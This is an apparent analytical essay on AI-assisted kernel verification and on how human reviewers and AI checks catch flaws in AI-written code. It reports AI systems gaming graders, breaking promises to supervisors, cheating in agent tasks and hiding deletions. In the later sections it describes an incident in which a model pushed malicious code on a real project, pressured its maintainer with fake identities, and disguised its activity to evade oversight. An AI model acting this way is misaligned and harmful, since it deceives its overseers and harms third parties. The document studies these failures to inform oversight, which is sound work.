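AI has reduced the human work needed to verify a small kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, October 2026) presents a proof about xv6, an MIT teaching system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. The two researchers designed the overall approach and helped with the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

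The xv6 proof took two researchers 102 days. If both worked full-time, that is a little over half a person-year, about a twentieth of what the original seL4 proof took. The comparison is rough because the MIT team did not write xv6 with verification in mind and the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof handles eight processor cores and a file system that survives power failures, but unlike seL4's proofs, it doesn't show that one program can't learn another's secrets.

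Each line of xv6 needed about 240 lines of proof, ten times as many as each line of seL4 originally needed. The length matters little because a program called Rocq checks every line of the proof, so a person has to read only the theorem and its assumptions.

The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, even though it is a small program that students study closely. Some of the bugs could crash the kernel. The rate of 1.7 bugs per 1,000 lines is within the range of one to three that Heiser gives as a rule of thumb for ordinary software.

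AI can also fill in steps of existing proofs. A system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4, far more than earlier AI systems. However, people had already written those theorems, and a kernel is not verified if a fifth of its theorems are unproved. The xv6 result is more significant because the researchers reached a complete theorem.

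The implications for large systems are less clear. At the xv6 project's rate, one such team would take about 1,700 years to verify 40 million lines, and 6,000 teams would take 102 days. These estimates hold only if effort grows in proportion to code size, which was not true of proofs written by hand. Many small programs may become worth verifying sooner, such as those that keep one clinic's data separate from another's on a shared server.

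### What the proofs leave out

A proof establishes only its theorem. The main theorem about xv6 guarantees that when someone types a command to print "hello world," the system prints nothing except those words or one of several possible error messages. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that a system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they had to run xv6 to see that it does respond.

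The clinic could make a more harmful omission by forgetting to remove a receptionist who left last year from its list of authorized staff. A proof that only people on the list can open patients' records would still hold, but the receptionist could still read them. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are not written in mathematics.

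A proof about a kernel also doesn't automatically help with a proof about a program that runs on it. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a long-standing gap between seL4's specifications and what developers of verified programs would need to rely on.

Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Programs that share a processor may leak secrets through how long their operations take, and the official processor descriptions that the proofs rely on deliberately leave out timing. Sison's team is trying to prove that seL4 prevents such leaks, but the proof depends on hardware makers guaranteeing more about their chips. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same parts of memory so often that it alters nearby data it has no permission to change. The official descriptions can also be wrong, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the one for the processor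 they used.

Some processors are designed to protect a program even from the computer's owner. They encrypt the program's memory and sign a statement of which program is running, so that a remote customer can check it. In October 2025, researchers published two attacks on such chips, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Both use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail. With TEE.fail, the researchers extracted keys that Intel's chips use to sign those statements. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one.

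Both attacks require someone to open the computer, so a criminal abroad can't use them against the clinic's server. The manufacturers don't claim to prevent physical attacks of this kind. But the attacks matter a great deal to a customer who rents a computer in someone else's building and relies on the chip because the staff there have access to the computer.

### Why platforms keep growing

Even if a small core can be made secure, companies may not want to sell one. Cambridge professor Ross Anderson doubted in 2001 that they would, since strict security makes applications harder to write. A company trying to make its system the standard needs other companies to write those applications, so it has a reason to leave security until later. By the time the system becomes the standard, thousands of programs depend on its loose security rules.

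The history of seL4 gives his objection some support. The kernel has no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes." Most of the successful products built on it came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Linux grew from about 26 million lines of code in 2018 to 40 million in 2025.

But small systems are becoming easier to use. Heiser's university has built LionsOS, a set of simple parts that run on seL4. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network device in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. LionsOS can also run unmodified Linux drivers in isolation, so a company doesn't have to rewrite everything at once. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in cars since 2024. Cars and aircraft suit this approach because their makers decide in advance which programs will run, while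 people expect a phone or an office computer to run almost anything.

Android is a better answer to Anderson's objection, because its programmers gained speed along with security. Vander Stoep reports that changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than those in C++. For medium and large changes, Google's programmers withdrew Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. Some of this difference may reflect which programmers and tasks moved to Rust first, although many of the programmers worked in both languages. A company will use a safer language that saves it time even if it doesn't care about security. Proofs do not yet save time on ordinary products, and the company that writes the clinic's booking program has little reason to pay for one while its customers choose programs by their features.

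## Which version applies when people approve an AI system's output

The company behind the clinic's booking program may never pay for a proof, but it can have a capable AI system write the code and an engineer read each change before it goes live. The engineer is an approver, a person who must consent before an output or action takes effect. An approver might also review a plan for moving the clinic's records to a new server, or the deletion of the old copies. Because the engineer has to catch the AI system's mistakes, the defender's dilemma may apply, depending on what a mistake can do and what happens after someone catches one.

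### One flaw is enough to reject

The engineer needs to find only one flaw in a change to reject it, so a bad change gets through only if the engineer misses every flaw. This puts the change's author in the position of Bejtlich's intruder.

This helps the engineer most when the author is careless. If the engineer catches each flaw with probability 30 percent, independently of the others, a change with n flaws gets rejected with probability 1 − 0.7^n. (The 30 percent is an illustration, not a measured rate.)

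| Flaws in each change | Changes rejected | Flaws let through per 100 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 97% | 28 |
| 3 | 66% | 103 |
| 1 | 30% | 70 |

An author who improves from ten flaws per change to one gets more than twice as many flaws past the engineer. The company is still better off, because it has 70 usable changes with one flaw each instead of three with ten each. But the engineer's approval is much weaker evidence that a change is perfect. If half of an author's changes are perfect, an approved change is perfect 97 percent of the time when the other half have ten flaws each, but only 59 percent of the time when they have one.

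The remaining flaws may also be harder to see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models produced outputs that were harder to criticize, and a study of four oversight games in which the overseer's success rate fell as the overseen system got stronger.

Uneven reading weakens the engineer's review, just as uneven monitoring weakens the defense of a chain of clinics. An engineer who reads 30 percent of the changes closely enough to find every flaw, and approves the rest unread, also catches 30 percent of all flaws but rejects only 30 percent of the changes that contain ten flaws.

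### What happens after a catch

The engineer reviews many of the AI system's changes over a year and has to reject every bad one, so the original slogan, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time, starts to fit again.

Suppose the engineer misses 20 percent of bad changes and the AI system submits ten of them. If a catch has no consequences for the system, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. If the first catch ends the sequence, because the company stops using the system or its developer repairs it, the probability is 20 percent, because the system gets a second attempt only if the first gets through.

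The engineer does better still if the harm requires several bad changes.

| Bad changes needed to cause the harm | Catches cost nothing | First catch ends the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 89% | 20% |
| Three | 32% | 0.8% |

The same engineer, with the same miss rate, can therefore face anything from near-certain failure to a risk below 1 percent.

Catching a bad change often doesn't lead to a repair of the whole system. The engineer may reject the change and ask for another, and a company that rents access to a model usually can't retrain it. If each catch has a 50 percent chance of ending the problem and bad changes otherwise keep coming, the chance that one eventually gets through is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 percent. If each catch has only a 10 percent chance of ending it, the chance that one gets through is 71 percent.

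### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a distinction in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) that fits the two rows of the table. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so only average behavior over a long period counts. Developers then have time to collect examples of bad behavior and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens.

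In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost. If a bad change to the clinic's reminder emails costs at most $200 and retraining takes effect after 50 changes, the clinic can lose at most $10,000 in the meantime. Fast retraining doesn't help if one bad action can publish every patient's records.

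The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. With 100 times as many decisions, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average loss allowed per decision falls by 90%.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano warned that a society could decline "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand." His argument also assumes that whoever retrains the system can tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose an engineer always notices one kind of flaw, which makes up 80 percent of the total, and never notices the other 20 percent. Retraining on the engineer's verdicts could eliminate the first kind and leave the second untouched. Without any change in how the engineer works, the miss rate would then rise from 20 percent to 100 percent.

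Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply Christiano's idea to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an isolated datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacenter. Buhl and colleagues argue that serious sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that training can keep bad actions too rare for the system to reach Z before the reset.

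If a system makes one error per 1,000 actions on average, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions is 63 percent, but the chance of five or more is about 0.4 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, and a single misunderstanding could easily cause five. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not strong with current techniques and that it fails when the stakes are high. If one action is enough to cause the harm, retraining comes too late. They suggest judging candidate actions before any takes effect, which is what an approver does.

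### Where the flaws come from

The calculations so far treat flaws as accidents. A flaw could also survive because training rewarded the system for getting approval, or because the system put it there on purpose.

The best-known experiment on training for approval is now in doubt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards meant to imitate human ratings, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18.3 on programs. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code. A longer post on the same critique reports that the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so from those examples a model could learn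 only to persuade. After the critics fixed the bugs and switched to a newer model, training appeared to greatly improve accuracy, though they reran only one of the three experiments.

An experiment with an AI judge gives better evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model approved its answers. As training went on, the judge approved more answers while fewer were correct. The researchers could see this only because they had the right answers, which they kept out of the training. A company that measured progress by the judge's approval rate would have thought the model was still improving.

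Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models learn to please whoever grades them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to do a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

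| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the copies could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The increase over training was weaker or uncertain in some ordinary coding tests, and models with safety training may behave differently.

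An engineer who saw only the 9 percent would think the late version fairly trustworthy. This matters for the calculation in which the first catch ends the sequence. Højmark and colleagues point out that correcting such a model may change only what it predicts a grader will reward in that setting. The catch would then fix only the behavior the engineer checks.

A model that seeks approval doesn't necessarily plant flaws. If an author did plant them, the engineer's average miss rate would be a poor guide to the chance of missing one. Suppose the engineer catches 95 percent of flaws in familiar code and 20 percent in unfamiliar code, and 80 percent of accidental flaws are in the familiar part. The overall miss rate is 20 percent. An author who put every flaw in the unfamiliar part would face a miss rate of 80 percent, so the first attempt would probably succeed, even if getting caught once would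 prevent any further attempts. Auditing parts at random helps only if the engineer can recognize the flaws in them.

### Asking a second system for the flaw

The engineer needs only one flaw to reject a change, and another AI system might be able to point it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. A change deserves approval only if it survives every possible objection, and nobody can check them all for a long program. A capable opponent trained to win will raise the best objection, so the judge may have to consider only that one. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

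One example involves counting prime numbers. Suppose a system states how many primes there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. The opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent chooses that half and asks again. After about 30 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In theory, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle much harder questions this way than by inspecting answers alone.

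But the opponent has to be able to find the error. In an "obfuscated argument," one step is false but neither side can feasibly work out which. If the argument has 1,000 steps, an opponent who guesses will miss the false step 99.9 percent of the time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of work, even if the dishonest side has vastly more computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with obfuscated arguments by having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true, so that it needn't identify the false one. According to Buhl and colleagues, this works only for questions whose answer doesn't change when those estimates are slightly off.

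Experiments with people give debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no meaningful change. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken view, so the improvement shows that debate can correct people. But guessing would give 50 percent, so 57.6 percent is a poor basis for approving anything irreversible. Combining several people's votes, with some counting for more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

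Judges can also be swayed by how a side argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changing this moved people's verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

When the judge is an AI model, whether a critic helps depends on the models. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic assess each answer and a weaker model judge it. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a company could get most of the benefit from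 a single independent critique.

When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when a program checked answers against the correct ones. But in early trials, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time because the judge favored long arguments, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

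### The author as an insider

Someone who breaks into the clinic's server from abroad chooses their own tools and hides their work. The company has much more control over an AI system it runs.

It can give the same task to several fresh copies and compare the results. A mistake that appears by chance in one run in ten will appear in all three runs only once in a thousand. But copies can share a mistake, as when Claude models reported the same nonexistent database flaw in all 25 runs of Snyk's test.

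With enough access to the model, researchers can examine and alter the copies too. Højmark and colleagues could measure the effect of a grader's preferences because they gave two copies of one model opposite information, which nobody can do with a burglar or an employee. They also cite a monitor of a model's internal activity that found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including ones where the model wrote nothing about grading. Such tests have limits, since some models recognized them as tests and answered accordingly.

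An AI system is more like an employee than a burglar. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made the employee comparison in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He argued that companies should treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. He wrote that companies should limit what a model can access, keep records it can't alter, and be able to reproduce how it got a result without relying on its own account. No model should be responsible for verifying its own work, he added, and an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

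Nadella traces part of this to the 1970s security principle behind James Anderson's reference monitor, which no program may bypass or alter. In Christiano's terms, limiting access lowers ρ, the most harm one decision can do, and an emergency stop limits how many decisions a faulty system can make. Both can turn a high-stakes job into a low-stakes one without making the engineer any better at finding flaws. They can't do this when the job itself requires dangerous access, as moving the clinic's only copy of its records does.

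The company is weaker in one important respect. An intruder has to explore a strange network, but an AI system that wrote most of the booking program may know it better than anyone at the company. The engineer can ask it to explain a change, but a single adviser's arguments didn't make people more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment of this kind, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second model may understand the code better than the engineer, but Nadella warns that one opaque model watching another can leave people with "nested black boxes."

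The engineer can still refuse a change without finding anything wrong with it. The clinic's website has to accept requests from strangers, but the engineer can send back any change that is too long or complicated to follow and ask for smaller pieces. The company loses some good work this way, and it loses more as the AI system's work gets harder for its engineers to follow.

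## How well human approvers catch flaws in practice

The engineer's 30 percent catch rate in the approval calculations was illustrative. In experiments, the catch rate has ranged from 3 percent to about 80 percent, depending on the flaw and on what the reviewers were looking for.

### Security flaws in code review

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each person's version contained one security flaw. For 80 reviewers, it was an SQL injection, a textbook mistake in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. For the other 66, it was a failure to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit for an unfair benefit.

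The researchers didn't mention security until the first review was over. They then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Negative numbers | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

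Both flaws come from failing to check a user's input, and reviewers could have spotted either from the code they were reviewing. Familiarity seems to explain much of the difference, since many who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half the participants found. Eight of those who never found the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. This complicates the idea that an engineer needs to find only one flaw to reject a change, because the author could fix the ordinary bug and resubmit the change with the security flaw still in it.

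A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help (*Less is More*, 2022). Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm experts have long considered unsafe.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the unsafe algorithm |
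| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist that fit this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61 percent for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent.)

Telling people to look for security flaws made them much more likely to find one. The paper says eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share who found the unsafe algorithm roughly tripled. The checklists made no significant difference, even though both included items pointing to the two flaws.

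The reviewers' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Several who had been told nothing about security said they focused on other things, such as readability. Three said finding the unsafe algorithm wasn't their job, and one of them assumed someone else would assess security separately, though an approver who assumes this may be the only one checking.

Attention to security may also have a cost. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who looked again after the warning found the ordinary bug.

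### More flaws and more reviewers

The approval calculations assumed that a reviewer catches each flaw independently of the others. The 2022 results allow a rough check. Among the 117 reviewers with security instructions, 46 percent found one flaw and 62 percent found the other. If the detections were independent, about 80 percent would have found at least one. The published totals imply that only about 72 percent did, so reviewers who missed one flaw were more likely to miss the other. A careless change is therefore somewhat more likely to get through than the formula predicts. Without security instructions, more than three-quarters of the reviewers missed both flaws.

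A company could also ask several people to review each change. At the 2021 detection rates for first reviews, three independent reviewers would have a better than 90 percent chance of catching the SQL injection, but it would take ten to have the same chance of catching the negative-number flaw. Reviewers with the same training will often miss the same flaws, so a company would need more of them in practice.

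*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites an earlier study that considered manual review expensive and possibly impractical for this reason. It also cites OWASP, which publishes security guidance and calls secure code review probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early. Both can be right, because a review may remove many flaws and still leave many behind.

### From the laboratory to real projects

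Catch rates in ordinary work could be higher or lower than these. The participants volunteered, knew that researchers would look at their reviews, and had only one short change to read. A tired engineer may do worse, but that engineer also knows the program, can run it, and can ask the author questions. Every change in the experiments had at least one serious flaw, while most real changes have none.

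Nobody can measure the catch rate directly, since that would require knowing about the flaws that everyone missed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, in which only about 1 percent of review comments concerned possible security flaws. This shows that reviewers seldom discuss security, but not how many flaws they overlooked. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

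### Approving what an agent does

When an AI agent writes the code, the approver has more to review than the finished code, because the agent may also ask to run commands, open files or install other software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the code. If an agent deletes the clinic's backups while fixing the booking form, the engineer could read every line of the form's new code without finding out.

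Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for approval before each such action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all requests. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, even if they have found no mistake in it.

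Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and the command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

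| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the AI check alone. The testers refused 5 percent of the 116 commands that the AI check allowed, well below their overall rate. The two safeguards often missed the same commands, so a person was a poor backup for the AI check.

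Testers also became less careful as requests accumulated, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may arise because people who approve everything quickly also get through more requests. But Anthropic had already described the problem in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which used the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Even early in a session, testers let through about five of every six dangerous commands, so asking less often would not be enough.

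The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than the clinic's engineer would be with real patient records. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the AI check the default.

The company's evidence from real use also favors the AI check but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the AI check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

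Many users had already stopped reviewing every request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites data showing that experienced users let Claude Code approve its own actions more often, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred to check in at important milestones and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

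Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to systems in use. Their review may work better if such requests are rare and the reviewer knows they are important, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What AI reviewers add

Unlike an AI check that blocks a command on its own, an AI critic that reports possible flaws to an engineer depends on the engineer's attention, and each false report uses up some of it.

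*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study in which 17 professional developers tried an AI tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities on their own companies' code. Only 18 percent of its alerts and 25 percent of its fixes were useful without significant problems. The tool therefore produced more than four poor alerts for each good one, and Axelsson's evidence suggests that this is enough for operators to stop trusting a device. The tool relied partly on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models produce far better reports, but duplicate reports have also burdened the Linux maintainers.

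Developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried two kinds of AI help with code review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that they generally preferred a tool that wrote its review first to one that waited for questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They also worried about false alarms and whether to trust the tool. Their preference doesn't show that the tool helped them catch more flaws.

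AI help can also make people overconfident. In another experiment cited in *Helpful or Harmful?*, 47 participants used an early OpenAI model to write code. Their code was less secure on four of five tasks, but they rated it as more secure. A similar experiment with 58 people found only marginal differences, so the effect probably depends on the task. Tests can also give false reassurance, because a patched program may pass all its tests and still contain the vulnerability the patch was meant to remove.

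The best evidence that AI critics help comes from the debate experiments, where a critic led some AI judges to approve fewer wrong answers. It remains unclear whether an engineer with a critic catches more security flaws than the critic alone, and the six extra commands that Anthropic's testers stopped are a reason to doubt it.

### More code, and how often agents cheat

AI also gives approvers more to read. Anthropic says teams and businesses using its AI check produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to review. If reviewers' total time stays the same, each change gets a fifth less time on average.

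Having less time probably hurts reviewers most when a flaw is unfamiliar. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who spent longer were significantly more likely to notice the password in the log, but not the unsafe algorithm. Braz and colleagues also found that reviewers with longer interruptions were less likely to notice the password. An engineer who knows that MD5 is unsafe can recognize the name at a glance, but finding the password requires following what the program does when something goes wrong.

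The number of flaws that get past the engineer also depends on how often the author introduces them. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

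Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The other rates in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last two columns apply the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, only as an illustration.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Uncaught by a reviewer who catches 13.6% | Uncaught by a check that catches 89% |
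| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 54% | 6.9% |

Replacing the human reviewer with the AI check cuts uncaught cheating by a factor of about eight, while replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra cuts it by a factor of almost 80. The company that writes the booking program could therefore reduce uncaught cheating more by choosing a better model than by improving its reviews.

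The real rates could be quite different. A dangerous command may be easier to notice than a file the agent deletes without saying so, and Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more chances to cheat than the booking program does. Even the best models need checking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. An engineer may find it hard to stay alert when a model cheats only once in 125 runs.

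### Flaws that someone wants approved

The flaws in the code-review experiments resembled common accidents, and nobody argued for them or tried to hide them. Someone who wants a malicious change approved can do both. Two open-source cases show what approvers face when this happens. Both are known only because someone noticed, and nobody can count the malicious changes that were approved and never discovered.

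The first case is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the overworked original maintainer to share control. Approval offered little protection against the backdoored versions Jia Tan released in early 2024, because Jia Tan was by then one of the approvers.

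About five weeks after the first of these releases, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins on his test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few ordinary servers. Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma held, since one sign was enough to expose the backdoor. But it took considerable luck for someone to notice and pursue such a small delay, and a backdoor that caused no delay might have spread much further.

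In the second case, the attacker was an AI model. In July 2026, AISI was testing models on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and without the usual safeguards against misuse. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

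The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that a member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance, not by a technical barrier.

The maintainer's suspicion did not stop the model. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left instructions that later agents found and used. In the approval calculations, the engineer's risk was much lower when the first catch ended the sequence. Here the sequence continued for about three days, until AISI's general security monitoring, which had not been designed to watch the test, flagged unusual traffic and staff shut down every run.

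An approver also can't rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations, where the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

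Automated checks can catch some deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's AI check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12 percent of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Anthropic described the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It published this description three days after AISI's first report on Mythos 5, although the model in AISI's test was doing a hacking task with its safeguards off.

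Jia Tan and the model both pressured a maintainer, but Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining trust, while the model's whole campaign lasted days. An AI system could also approach many projects at once. Suppose each maintainer independently refused 95 percent of malicious changes, a much higher rate than reviewers achieved in any of these experiments. An attacker who submitted one to each of 100 projects would still have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.
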